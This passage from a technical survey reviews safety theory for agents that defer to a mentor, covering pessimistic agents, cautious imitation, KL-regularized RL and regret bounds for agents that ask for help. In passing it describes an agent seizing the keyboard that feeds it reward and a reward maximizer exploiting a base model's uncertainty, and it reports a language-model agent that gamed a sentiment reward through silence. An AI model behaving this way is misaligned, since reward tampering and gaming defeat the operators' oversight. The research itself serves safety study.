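In the earlier example, pressing a button brings a jackpot in one environment and destruction in another. A Bayes-optimal agent that gives the jackpot environment a weight of 0.6 keeps pressing until something happens. Mentee follows the same policy whenever it isn't deferring to the mentor, so if the environment is the deadly one, it eventually destroys itself.

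It would do so even after watching a mentor who always avoids the button. Mentee treats its beliefs about the environment and about the mentor as independent, so the mentor's choices are evidence only about the mentor. It can become almost certain that the mentor never presses the button and still give the jackpot a weight of 0.6. In Kosoy's scheme, each candidate pairs an environment with an advisor's policy, so if the advisor avoids an action, that can be evidence that the action is fatal.

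Even the safety of the mentor's exploration depends on what happens after the mentor's turn. Mentee decides at each step whether to hand control to the mentor, so it may take control back halfway through something the mentor has started. For example, a careful driver may pull out to overtake a lorry expecting to finish the manoeuvre, which could be dangerous if Mentee takes the wheel midway. BoMAI avoids this problem within an episode by leaving the mentor in charge until the episode ends.

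Mentee takes the fatal action in the button example to get reward, so a better rule for asking the mentor would not remove the danger. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) changed how the agent exploits, by making it judge each plan by the worst case among the environments it finds most plausible.

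## Pessimistic agents that avoid causing unprecedented events

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, like Mentee, has a mentor and a list of candidate environments that must include the true one. It plans for the worst case, whereas Mentee, when it isn't asking for help, averages over all its candidates, so a large reward in one can outweigh a disaster in another.

### How the agent chooses and when it asks

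The agent ranks the candidates by their current weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a share $\beta$ of its belief. Call this set $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t$. The agent then follows the policy with the best worst case in the set:

$$\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t} V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$$

Suppose there are four candidates with weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.06 and 0.04. With $\beta = 0.95$, the agent considers the first three. One plan has values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 under these three, and another has values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. The agent takes the second plan because its worst-case value is 0.4 rather than 0.1, even though the first has a much higher expected value. With $\beta = 0.8$, it would ignore the third candidate and take the first plan.

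In the earlier button example, a Bayes-optimal agent that gave the jackpot environment a weight of 0.6 kept pressing. A pessimistic agent with the same beliefs and a $\beta$ of 0.6 or more considers both environments and does not press the button. A low $\beta$ can be worse than no pessimism. If the jackpot environment has a weight of 0.52 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the pessimistic agent considers only that environment and presses, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent would not.

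An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new by itself, so it needs a mentor to show it what is worth doing. At each step, it draws one environment and one mentor policy at random from its beliefs and calculates the value $X$ that the mentor would achieve if both guesses were right. It compares this with $Y$, the worst-case value of its own best policy, and asks the mentor if

$$X > Y + Z,$$

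where $Z$ is a random positive number. If $Z$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, and $X$ is 0.8 and $Y$ is 0.5, the agent asks with probability 0.15. Mentee's rule depends on how much the agent expects to learn, but this one depends on how much reward the mentor might add.

The agent also asks whenever $Y$ is 0, which means that every available policy might bring no reward. To ensure that this happens only finitely often, the agent's actual rewards must stay above some fixed positive number.

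Rohin Shah, commenting on the forum post about Cohen and Hutter's agent, points out that with this rule the designers don't need to build a separate detector for unfamiliar situations. In a new situation, the plausible candidates give different predictions, which makes the worst case worse and the agent more likely to ask.

### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove the same two guarantees as for Mentee. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as a mentor who takes over from its current position, and the query probability $\theta$ goes to zero. Pessimism therefore doesn't stop the agent from reaching the mentor's level, whatever $\beta$ is.

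The proof starts from the fact that, as a Bayesian learner accumulates data, each candidate either comes to make the same predictions as the true environment or loses its weight. Eventually the set $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t$ contains only candidates whose predictions come to match, so the agent's worst-case estimate of its own policy's value approaches the real value.

The last step is to show that the mentor cannot keep doing better than the agent. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose that the mentor's value exceeded the agent's by 0.1 infinitely often. Each time, the agent would have at least some fixed chance of drawing the true environment, the true mentor policy and a small $Z$, and so of asking the mentor. It would therefore also have a fixed chance of following the mentor for any given number of steps in a row. Its plausible candidates would then become accurate about where, say, 22 steps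 of mentoring lead. If the mentor's advantage arose within those steps, it would show up in the agent's worst-case estimates, and the agent would act accordingly. The advantage would thus have to come from later rewards, which is a contradiction because they carry less than 0.1 of the total weight.

Ebtekar and Cohen count the lack of a convergence rate and the restriction to one mentor among the result's weaknesses. They also find the agent's query rule and its search for a worst case needlessly complicated. Their own agent gets its pessimism from its range of possible rewards instead.

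### The safety theorem

For this theorem, an event $E$ is a set of histories that each end with an action, and it happens when the agent's history belongs to the set. "Somebody has just pressed the red button" is one example. Let $\mu_E$ be an environment that behaves exactly like the true environment $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Write $w$ for the prior weight of $\mu$, and $c$ for the prior weight of $\mu_E$ divided by that of $\mu$. If $\mu_E$ is on the agent's list, then

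$$\mathrm{P}(\text{an action of the agent's own is the first to cause } E) \;\le\; \frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}.$$

The proof has four steps. First, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so the weight of $\mu_E$ remains exactly $c$ times that of $\mu$ until then.

Second, the candidates outside $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t$ have a combined weight of less than $1-\beta$, so $\mu_E$ must be in the set if its weight is above $1-\beta$.

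Third, while $\mu_E$ is in the set, any plan that would immediately cause $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. If another plan has a positive worst-case value, the agent follows that plan. Otherwise $Y$ is 0 and the agent asks the mentor. In both cases, the agent's own action does not cause $E$.

The agent can therefore be the first to cause $E$ only if the weight of the true environment falls to $(1-\beta)/c$ or lower. This is unlikely. When $\mu$ is the true environment, the expected value of the reciprocal of its weight after the next observation equals its present value, as with a share price in a fair market. An investor who sold only after the price had risen a hundredfold couldn't expect a profit, so such a rise has probability at most 1/100. In general, the weight ever falls to a fraction $1/k$ of its starting value with probability at most $1/k$. Setting $k = c\,w/(1-\beta)$ gives the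 theorem.

For example, let $c = 0.001$ and $w = 0.01$, so that $\mu_E$ starts with a weight of $10^{-5}$. To bring the bound down to 1 per cent, the designers need

$$1-\beta \;\le\; 0.01 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 = 10^{-7},$$

or a $\beta$ of at least 0.9999999. At this level, $\mu_E$ stays in the set unless its weight falls to a hundredth of where it started, which happens with probability at most 1 per cent.

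The event in this example is very simple. If each extra bit in a candidate's program halves its prior weight, a $c$ of 0.001 means that $E$ takes about 10 bits to describe. For an event that takes 100 bits, $c$ is about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, and the same bound requires $1-\beta$ to be about $8 \times 10^{-35}$. The catastrophes that people worry about probably take many more than 100 bits.

Ebtekar and Cohen object that the bound is also looser for more complex environments, since these have a lower $w$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose every action for an initial period, so that the true environment gains weight before the agent takes over. If its weight rose from 0.01 to 0.5, a $\beta$ of 0.999995 would be enough in the first example. But this can't raise $c$, because nothing that happens before $E$ distinguishes $\mu$ from $\mu_E$.

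### Which events the theorem covers

The theorem's main attraction is that nobody has to define $E$ or be able to recognize it. In the forum post, Cohen mentions "everyone is probably about to die" as a possible $E$. But the designers need an upper bound on the computation needed to determine whether $E$ has happened, because the agent's list must contain $\mu_E$.

Cohen and Hutter meet this condition by listing every environment that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory. A program for $\mu_E$ has to simulate $\mu$ and check at every step whether $E$ has happened, and do both within these limits. If the limit on total running time grows as $t^3$, for instance, the check at step $t$ can take time of order $t^2$.

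The theorem concerns actions that cause $E$ immediately. It can also cover delayed effects, because "the agent takes an action that will eventually cause a fire with probability at least one half" is itself an event. But a program that recognizes this event has to predict the action's consequences, which may take far more computation than recognizing a fire. The designers would have to allow for this in the limits, and probably choose a higher $\beta$.

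The protection also ends once the event has happened for the first time. After the mentor presses the red button, $\mu_E$ predicts zero reward from then on, so the next positive reward refutes it. The agent may then press the button too, even if the mentor pressed it by mistake. The protection lasts for actions that the mentor would never take. If such actions can be recognized within the computational limits, the probability that the agent ever takes one goes to zero as $\beta$ approaches 1.

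### Good novelties blocked with the bad

The same level of pessimism covers many events at once, which makes the guarantee much stronger. The guarantee can fail only if the true environment's weight falls too low. While that weight stays high enough, the agent will not be the first to cause *any* event with a relative weight of at least $c$. This includes welcome events. If nobody has ever mixed two particular chemicals, the agent will not mix them, even if the result would be a medicine.

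Even reaching a particular time step is an event. One candidate predicts that all rewards will stop at step 1,000,000, and its program is fairly short because 1,000,000 is a round number. If $\beta$ is high enough to include this candidate, every plan at that step has a worst case of 0, so the agent has to ask the mentor. The next reward then refutes the candidate. A very pessimistic agent has to rule out many such candidates, which helps explain why Cohen says that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting.

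Cohen wrote in the post that he did not know how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to trust. Shah discusses this concern and compares the proposal with impact measures, which penalize an AI system for large effects on the world. He doubts that any method that ignores what people value can both rule out all catastrophes and be useful enough to compete with other AI techniques. But he thinks people underrate the basic idea, because in some sense AI systems only have to avoid doing drastic things in new situations.

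Cohen and Hutter reply informally that an agent with $\beta = 0.99$ can use any regularity that its observations make more than about 99 per cent certain, and that people probably overlook such regularities very often. A 99 per cent pessimistic agent might therefore outperform its human mentor by a wide margin. This is plausible, but the safety theorem needs a $\beta$ of 0.9999999 for a 10-bit event, so it does not guarantee that this agent would avoid one.

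The second argument is that a much lower level of pessimism could be enough to prevent one important kind of failure. Suppose operators reward an agent by typing numbers on a keyboard. In one candidate model, the reward depends on how satisfied the operators are. In another, it depends only on which keys somebody presses. Both fit ordinary experience equally well. A Bayes-optimal agent that takes the second model seriously has a reason to seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that considers both expects little reward from seizing it, because the operators would be dissatisfied and the first model would then predict a low reward. If the agent assigned each model a probability of 45 per cent, any $\beta$ of 0.45 or more would make it consider both.

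This argument depends on the harmless candidate having substantial weight, which nobody has proved. Cohen and Hutter say that, in the spirit of pessimism, reassuring arguments like this one need more rigour than worrying ones.

### Departing from the mentor

Cohen and Hutter had also wondered whether the agent would become indistinguishable from its mentor as $\beta$ approached 1. A simple counterexample shows that it does not. The agent chooses heads or tails at each step, and gets a reward of 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails. The mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, so its value is 3/4.

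By the performance theorem, the agent's value must eventually stay close to 3/4 or above, even at steps where it chooses tails. With $\gamma = 0.9$, choosing tails and then alternating between heads and tails has a value of only about 0.737, so in the long run the agent's share of heads must stay above one half by a fixed margin. A statistician watching the choices will therefore become 99 per cent sure that they don't come from a fair coin. This happens with probability 1, whatever $\beta$ is, although it would be unlikely if the mentor made every choice.

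This is consistent with the safety theorem, even though the statistician's becoming 99 per cent sure is itself an event. For $\beta$ close to 1, the agent is very unlikely to make the choice that first causes the event, but the mentor may make it. Here, the agent brings the count of heads close to the threshold, and the mentor's coin then lands heads. This does no harm in this case, and the agent is right to prefer heads. But a mentor who would almost never cause an event alone may still cause it from a situation the agent has created.

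### Computing the worst case

No computer can run the agent when its list of candidates is rich. To estimate values to within 0.01 when $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent has to look 459 steps ahead. With two actions and two possible responses from the environment at each step, there are $4^{459}$, or about $10^{276}$, possible futures to consider, and the agent also has to find the worst case among its plausible candidates for each plan.

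Cohen suggests approximating the worst case with an adversary, a second program that receives the agent's plan and searches for a simple model that fits past observations but predicts that the plan will do badly. The safety theorem would then hold only if the adversary reliably found the relevant $\mu_E$. One of Cohen's main reasons to be "pessimistic about pessimism" is that approximations might ruin the safety results.

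### Cautious imitation

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies a similar idea to an agent that receives no rewards and only tries to act as its mentor would. The agent acts in a general environment that never resets, whereas earlier theory on imitation assumed an environment that restarts, so that a learner could crash one car and continue in another.

The imitator keeps a list of candidate policies for the mentor. It considers a candidate plausible if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that candidate and all those ranked above it. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any plausible candidate gives. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and it asks the mentor with the remaining probability:

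$$\theta = 1 - \sum_{a}\,\min_{\pi \text{ plausible}} \pi(a \mid h_{<t})$$

For instance, one plausible candidate could go left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, while another goes each way with probability 0.5. The imitator would then go left with probability 0.5, go right with probability 0.3 and ask with probability 0.2.

As long as the mentor's true policy is among the plausible ones, the lowest probability they assign to an action is at most the mentor's probability of taking it, so the imitator is no more likely than the mentor to take that action without asking. Counting the times it asks, each action is at most $1+\theta$ times as likely as it would be with the mentor in control, and an action the mentor would never take remains impossible. The true policy stays plausible at all times with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w(\pi^{h})$, where $w(\pi^{h})$ is its prior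 weight.

The imitator also asks less and less often. With $A$ available actions,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\theta(h_{<t})^{3}\right] \;\le\; \frac{A}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w(\pi^{h})}+12\right).$$

This is a finite bound, which the pessimistic agent lacks, but it is extremely loose. If the mentor's policy has a prior weight of 0.01 and the designers want a 99 per cent probability that it stays plausible, they need $\alpha = 0.0001$. With two actions, the right-hand side is about $5 \times 10^{15}$. Since $\alpha$ must be smaller than $w(\pi^{h})$, the bound grows at least as the fourth power of $1/w(\pi^{h})$. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and don't know whether a better rate is possible.

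They also prove that events that would be extremely unlikely under the mentor remain unlikely under the imitator, provided that the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. This bound is also weak. With the figures above and a run of 1,000 steps, it constrains only events whose probability under the mentor is below roughly 1 in $10^{7{,}000{,}000}$. For a run this short, the factor of $1+\theta$ gives a better bound, because probabilities can at most double at each step. But that still allows an increase by a factor of $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$, so neither bound usefully limits the probability of ordinary rare accidents.

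A small simulation gave much better results than these bounds suggest. The mentor recommends restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, each time specifying four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the mentor says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ possible mentor policies. A client quits if the recommendations fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times better than the mentor's own probabilities for that client.

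Over 20 runs with $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit. A client needed a recommendation on about three steps in eight, so the mentor handled roughly 4 per cent of the recommendations. At step 1,000 of one run, the plausible candidates gave a particular recommendation probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44. The true probability was 0.22, and the imitator used the lowest value, 0.11. The true policy was certain to be on the list of candidates, which made the task easier. A real person's policy probably would not be on the list, and Cohen and colleagues leave that case to future work.

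### Staying close to a predicted mentor

An imitator can't do much better than its mentor. One compromise is to let an agent maximize reward but penalize it for straying too far from a trusted policy. Developers of language models have often done this during reinforcement learning by limiting the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and a base model trained only to predict human-written text. The divergence is the amount of evidence an observer could expect to get from the actions alone that the new policy, rather than the base model, was choosing them.

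Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this constraint becomes unreliable when the base model is a Bayesian predictor of the trusted people, because an agent can stay close to a prediction of people's behavior without staying close to the behavior itself. Suppose the people never take a certain action, but the base model, because of its remaining uncertainty, gives that action a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that matches the base model, taking the action once in 1,000 times, has zero divergence from the base model but infinite divergence from the people.

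The main theorem shows how an agent could exploit this uncertainty in a new situation. For every candidate model of the people, there is a second model that behaves identically until some event $E$ first happens, and then searches for a policy with near-maximal reward and follows it. If specifying $E$, the reward function and the search takes 20 extra bits, the second model has at least about a millionth of the first's weight, and no data from before $E$ can reduce this ratio. Once $E$ happens, the base model must therefore assign a probability of at least about one in a million to the people becoming single-minded reward maximizers. The agent can then maximize reward in the same way, and its total divergence from the base model will be at most about 20 bits (14 nats), however long it continues.

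The twin here has the same structure as $\mu_E$ in the safety theorem, but the opposite effect. The pessimistic agent acts on the worst plausible prediction, so a candidate it can't rule out makes it more careful. A reward maximizer instead looks for the best result the base model allows, so it has more freedom when the base model can't rule out a candidate.

More training data helps only to the extent that it makes simple unprecedented events harder to find. This happens very slowly, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

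Another experiment used the language model Mixtral. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified base model played the student. A separate program scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The agent could diverge from the base model by at most 10 or 20 nats in total over the conversation.

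With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. An empty reply counts as neutral and gets a reward of 0.5, and because empty replies are short, many of them fit into one conversation. The agent used much of its budget at the start, when the base model gave silence a low probability. After several empty replies, the base model predicted more silence, so continuing used very little of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent did the same, but less consistently.

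Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of conversations and judged the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7 per cent of cases and better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7 per cent. It judged the 10-nat agent better than the 20-nat agent in 82.3 per cent. Lengthening the conversation without raising the total budget did not weaken the effect, as the proportion of empty messages stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

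A budget of 10 nats lets an agent adopt a pattern that the base model gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from real people than from the model of them. This is good evidence that a reward maximizer can amplify simple behaviour that a predictor hasn't ruled out, but weaker evidence for the full theorem, because the agent had no clever plan for maximizing reward and its silence was simple for other reasons. Cohen and colleagues also discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because that agent had not learned to get as much reward as the others.

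A reader of the forum post on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggested applying the penalty at several scales, so that a summary of the conversation would have to look normal as well as each token. A teacher who never speaks would presumably fail this test. The reader thought a penalty based on the true human policy would do this automatically, and said someone would have to test whether it works with a learned policy.

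Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base model with the cautious imitator from 2021. As long as the people's true policy remains plausible, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people would. An agent therefore diverges from the people no more than it diverges from the imitator, so limiting its divergence from the imitator to 10 nats also keeps it within 10 nats of the people. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as moving from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

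In some situations, the imitator assigns so little probability to every action that no policy fits within the budget. The agent then has to stop or ask for help. Staying close to human behaviour also limits how far the agent can surpass people, and Cohen and colleagues expect performance that is "decently" superhuman at best. They did not test the proposal, because they had no practical way to build the imitator. A start might be to train several models and use the lowest probability any of them assigns, but where a catastrophe is possible, the researchers would want a strong argument that the models cover every plausible account of what people would do.

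## Regret bounds for agents that ask for help or abstain, 2024–2026

The reward guarantees for Mentee and the pessimistic agent compare the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current position. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent can meet this standard even after ruining its position. For example, an agent might wreck a delivery van that its mentor would have driven safely for years. It can still meet the standard because it is compared with a mentor who starts with the wrecked van.

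The pessimistic agent's safety theorem limits the probability of the crash, but not the reward the agent loses along the way. Plaut and colleagues wanted one result that covers both, in which regret is measured from a common start and both regret and the number of queries grow more slowly than time. Kosoy, as well as Maillard and colleagues, had proved such bounds for MDPs with finitely many states. An agent with enough time could ask about every state in such an MDP, but an agent in the real world will probably never see exactly the same state twice.

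### Survival as a product

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, began with a simpler problem in which the agent only has to survive. At each step it sees an input $x_t$ and either takes an action or asks the mentor, who then chooses the action. Action $a$ avoids catastrophe with probability $p_t(x_t,a)$, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. The chance of surviving all $T$ steps is the product of these probabilities, and the agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own:

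$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(x_t,\pi^{h}(x_t)) \;-\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(x_t,a_t)$$

Here $\pi^{h}$ is the mentor's policy, which doesn't have to be the best possible.

A product is a much stricter objective than an average, because small risks add up over a long run. Ordinary regret bounds only require the average loss per step to go to zero, but here the total extra risk must go to zero as $T$ grows. Later steps never cancel earlier risks, so the total can't fall within a single run. An agent preparing for a longer run must therefore be so much more careful at each step that its total extra risk is lower than in a shorter run.

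The agent never observes $p_t$, because in practice people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

### Local generalization

If inputs never repeat, the mentor's answer for one input is useful only if it tells the agent something about others. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. For some constant $L$ and any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

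$$\left|\,p_t(x,\pi^{h}(x)) - p_t(x,\pi^{h}(x'))\,\right| \;\le\; L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

Suppose the agent faces input $x$ and remembers what the mentor did at $x'$. Copying that action, instead of taking the one the mentor would choose at $x$, changes the risk by at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$. If $L = 0.1$ and the distance is 0.02, copying adds at most 0.002 to the risk.

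For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer, so advice about one is useful for the other. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, describing spots by size alone would violate the assumption. A better description would have to place these two spots further apart.

The assumption also implies that where the mentor switches from one action to another, the two actions must be almost equally safe. For example, if a driver brakes when an obstacle is 20 metres away but not when it is 20.1 metres away, then not braking at 20 metres must be nearly as safe as braking. The assumption fails if an action is safe on one side of a line and fatal just beyond it, such as a step near a cliff edge, unless the description of the inputs separates the two sides.

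Plaut and colleagues show that an assumption of this kind is necessary. Without it, any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, so the agent would have to predict the mentor perfectly. No agent can do this with a number of queries that grows more slowly than $T$, even if the mentor's policy comes from a simple class and the inputs are random.

### Why the agent may have to keep asking

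Local generalization isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that worst-case regret tends to 1 for any algorithm whose number of queries grows more slowly than $T$. This means that in the worst case the agent almost certainly doesn't survive, even though the mentor certainly would. The result holds even if the inputs are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows $L$ and all the inputs in advance.

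The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe throughout. The other action is also safe at the section's edges, but its risk rises at rate $L$ towards the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the better action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. The mentor's answer in one section therefore gives the agent no information about the others.

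Plaut and colleagues set the number of sections to the geometric mean of the number of queries and the number of steps. With too few sections, the agent could ask once in each. With as many sections as steps, each would be so narrow that the wrong action would hardly be dangerous. If $L = 1$, even an agent that chose wrongly at every step would then survive with a probability of at least about 0.61.

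With 100 million steps, 10,000 queries and $L = 1$, there are a million sections. The agent can ask in at most 1 per cent of them. In the rest it has to guess, and is wrong half the time on average. A wrong action carries an average risk of just one in 4 million, but the agent takes about 50 million of them, so its chance of survival is about 4 in a million.

### Mentors with learnable policies

The mentor's policy in this proof becomes more complicated as the run gets longer, because it needs a separate rule for every section. Plaut and colleagues therefore study mentors whose policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn.

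The VC dimension is one measure of how simple a class of policies is. For policies that choose between two actions, it is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign the actions in every possible combination. The class of rules of the form "brake above a certain speed" has a VC dimension of 1, because for any single speed some rules brake and others don't, but no rule brakes at the lower of two speeds and not at the higher.

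A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are sufficiently random, meaning no region comes up more than $1/\sigma$ times as often as it would under a uniform distribution. If an adversary can choose the exact inputs, the main theorem requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner. The braking rules have an infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary can keep choosing speeds between the highest at which the mentor is known not to brake and the lowest at which it is known to brake, forcing one mistake after another.

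The algorithm combines an ordinary learner with a test for familiarity. The learner keeps a weight for each candidate policy, consults the mentor at random steps, and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the mentor. At each step it proposes an action. The agent takes that action if the current input is within a threshold distance of an earlier input where it asked for help and the mentor chose the same action. Otherwise, it asks for help.

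The learner makes few mistakes, and the familiarity test limits how much each one adds to the risk. With $L = 0.1$ and a threshold of 0.01, a mistake adds at most 0.001, so 50 mistakes add at most 0.05. If each input is described by $n$ numbers, the regret is at most of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of queries at most of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, ignoring logarithms. Both the regret and the share of steps at which the agent asks for help therefore go to zero as $T$ grows.

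The paper also has an algorithm for inputs on a line, which an adversary may choose freely. The agent divides the line into short intervals, asks once in each, and then repeats the mentor's answer there. Once it has used an interval a certain number of times, it splits the interval in half and asks again in each half. Suppose the mentor's policy divides the line into at most $K$ segments, with one action in each. If the agent starts with $g$ intervals per unit of length and the inputs span a length of $\ell$, then

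$$R_T \le \frac{2LKT}{g^{2}}, \qquad \text{number of queries} \le (\ell+4)\,g .$$

These bounds have no hidden constants. For a braking rule with two segments, $L = 1$, inputs between 0 and 1, and a million steps, setting $g$ to 31,623 limits regret to 0.004 and queries to 158,000. The agent therefore asks for help on at most 16 per cent of its steps and is at most 0.4 percentage points more likely than its mentor to cause a catastrophe.

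This algorithm succeeds even against an adversary who can force it to make unlimited mistakes. To keep forcing them, the adversary has to choose speeds ever closer to the mentor's threshold. Local generalization ensures that braking and not braking are almost equally safe near that threshold, so the mistakes soon do almost no harm.

### From survival to reward

The 2024 model only partly addresses the objection to Mentee's guarantee, because the agent's and the mentor's products are both calculated on the inputs that arise while the agent is in control. If the agent drives onto an icy mountain road, the formula compares it with a mentor on the same road. The model also includes no goal other than survival. Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether an agent in an MDP with traps and no resets could keep both its regret and its queries sublinear.

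Plaut and colleagues solved this problem in 2025, in the paper that contains their objection. The mentor and the agent now start in the same state and follow separate paths:

$$\mathrm{Regret} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s^{h}_t,\pi^{h}(s^{h}_t)) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $s^{h}_t$ is the mentor's state at step $t$ and $s_t$ is the agent's. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is $T-1$.

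The proof uses three reductions, each turning a method for one problem into a method for a harder one. It begins with a standard learner that sees the mentor's choice after every step.

To learn from fewer answers, the agent asks at random, on $k$ of the $T$ steps on average, and the learner ignores the other steps. The bound on its mistakes over the whole run is then $T/k$ times the bound for $k$ fully supervised steps. For example, a bound of 10 mistakes in 1,000 supervised steps becomes a bound of 1,000 mistakes in a run of 100,000 steps with 1,000 queries. The most common bounds allow about $\sqrt{k}$ mistakes in $k$ supervised steps, which is too many for the rest of the proof. Here the bound is of order $\log k$ because the policy class contains the mentor's own policy, which predicts the mentor perfectly.

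**Avoiding catastrophe.** The agent adds the familiarity test, which limits the total extra risk to at most $L\varepsilon M$, where $M$ is the learner's average number of mistakes and $\varepsilon$ is the threshold distance. The number of queries stays limited because each answer makes the surrounding region familiar for that action. If the agent has to ask even though the learner proposed the right action, the state must be more than $\varepsilon$ away from every earlier such state with the same action. Only about $1/\varepsilon^{n}$ of these states fit into a region of unit size.

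Extending the result to earning reward doesn't change the algorithm. The agent never sees $p_t$, so its behaviour can't depend on $p_t$, and the bound on its extra risk holds for every $p_t$ that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose $p_t$ for the proof. They set it to the probability that the next state falls within some set of states, so a "catastrophe" means missing that set. Since the agent's extra risk of missing is small for every choice of sets, the agent is about as likely as the mentor to be in any given set of states at any given time.

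If these probabilities differ by at most 0.03, being in worse states costs the agent at most 0.03 units of reward per step. Taking worse actions than the mentor costs little more, because the agent seldom departs from what the mentor would do. The regret is therefore at most about $T$ times the bound on extra risk. With $k = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ and $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$, this gives the final theorem. Regret and queries are both at most of order

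$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

ignoring logarithms and other factors. As far as Plaut and colleagues know, this is the first such guarantee for infinite MDPs in which some mistakes are permanent.

Under these assumptions, the agent seldom asks its mentor for help in situations the mentor would never have got into, because the distribution of the agent's states stays close to the mentor's. The proof therefore also eases an earlier worry about delegation.

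### The cost of dimension

The bounds get much worse as the number of dimensions grows. The table gives the 2025 bounds on catastrophe avoidance for a run of a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. The last column gives the run length at which the bound on extra risk falls to 0.01.

| Dimensions ($n$) | Queries | Total extra risk | Steps for an extra risk of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
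| 1 | 32,000 | 0.03 | $10^{8}$ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 0.10 | $10^{12}$ |
| 5 | 320,000 | 0.32 | $10^{24}$ |
| 10 | 530,000 | 0.53 | $10^{44}$ |

In ten dimensions, the agent could ask for help on more than half of its steps and still be 53 percentage points more likely than its mentor to cause a catastrophe. The bound on regret in MDPs has the same exponent as the bound on queries, so in ten dimensions the agent could also lose about 0.53 units of reward per step, out of a maximum of 1.

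Nearby examples are harder to find in a space with many dimensions. In one dimension, the threshold for a million steps is 0.001, and about 1,000 answers per action are enough to cover a range of length 1. In ten dimensions, the threshold is 0.28, which is a large distance to call "familiar" if each coordinate runs from 0 to 1, and covering the space still takes about 285,000 answers per action. In $n$ dimensions, part of the query bound also grows with the $n$th power of the distance between the two states farthest apart, so doubling that distance in ten dimensions multiplies this part by 1,024.

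The 2024 algorithm asks for help more often and takes less risk. For a million steps in one dimension, again ignoring constants, its bounds are 100,000 queries and 0.01 extra risk. In ten dimensions, the query bound rises to about 720,000.

Traps don't seem to cause the poor exponent. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for infinite MDPs in which the learner can recover from every mistake. To improve the bounds, Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent recorded examples at the start, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with queries.

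### What the theorems take for granted

The agent only needs to measure how far the current state is from the nearest relevant example, without knowing $L$ or how to describe its situation as a list of numbers. But Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. An agent with a poor detector could treat a dangerous new situation as familiar and act without asking for help.

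Local generalization is also a stronger assumption in the MDP theorem than in the survival model, because it applies to the probabilities of the next state as well as to safety. Suppose a driver goes round an obstacle on the left when slightly left of centre and on the right when slightly right of centre. Both routes are safe, so this policy can satisfy the survival model's assumption. But the two actions lead to different places, so the MDP theorem requires the agent's measure of distance to put the two starting positions at least $1/L$ apart, even though they are physically almost the same.

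The condition that inputs be sufficiently random is also restrictive. In an MDP, it means that no action can lead to a single predictable state out of infinitely many, which excludes most deterministic machines. The theorem covers these machines only if the mentor's policy class has a finite Littlestone dimension, and even the class of simple braking rules does not.

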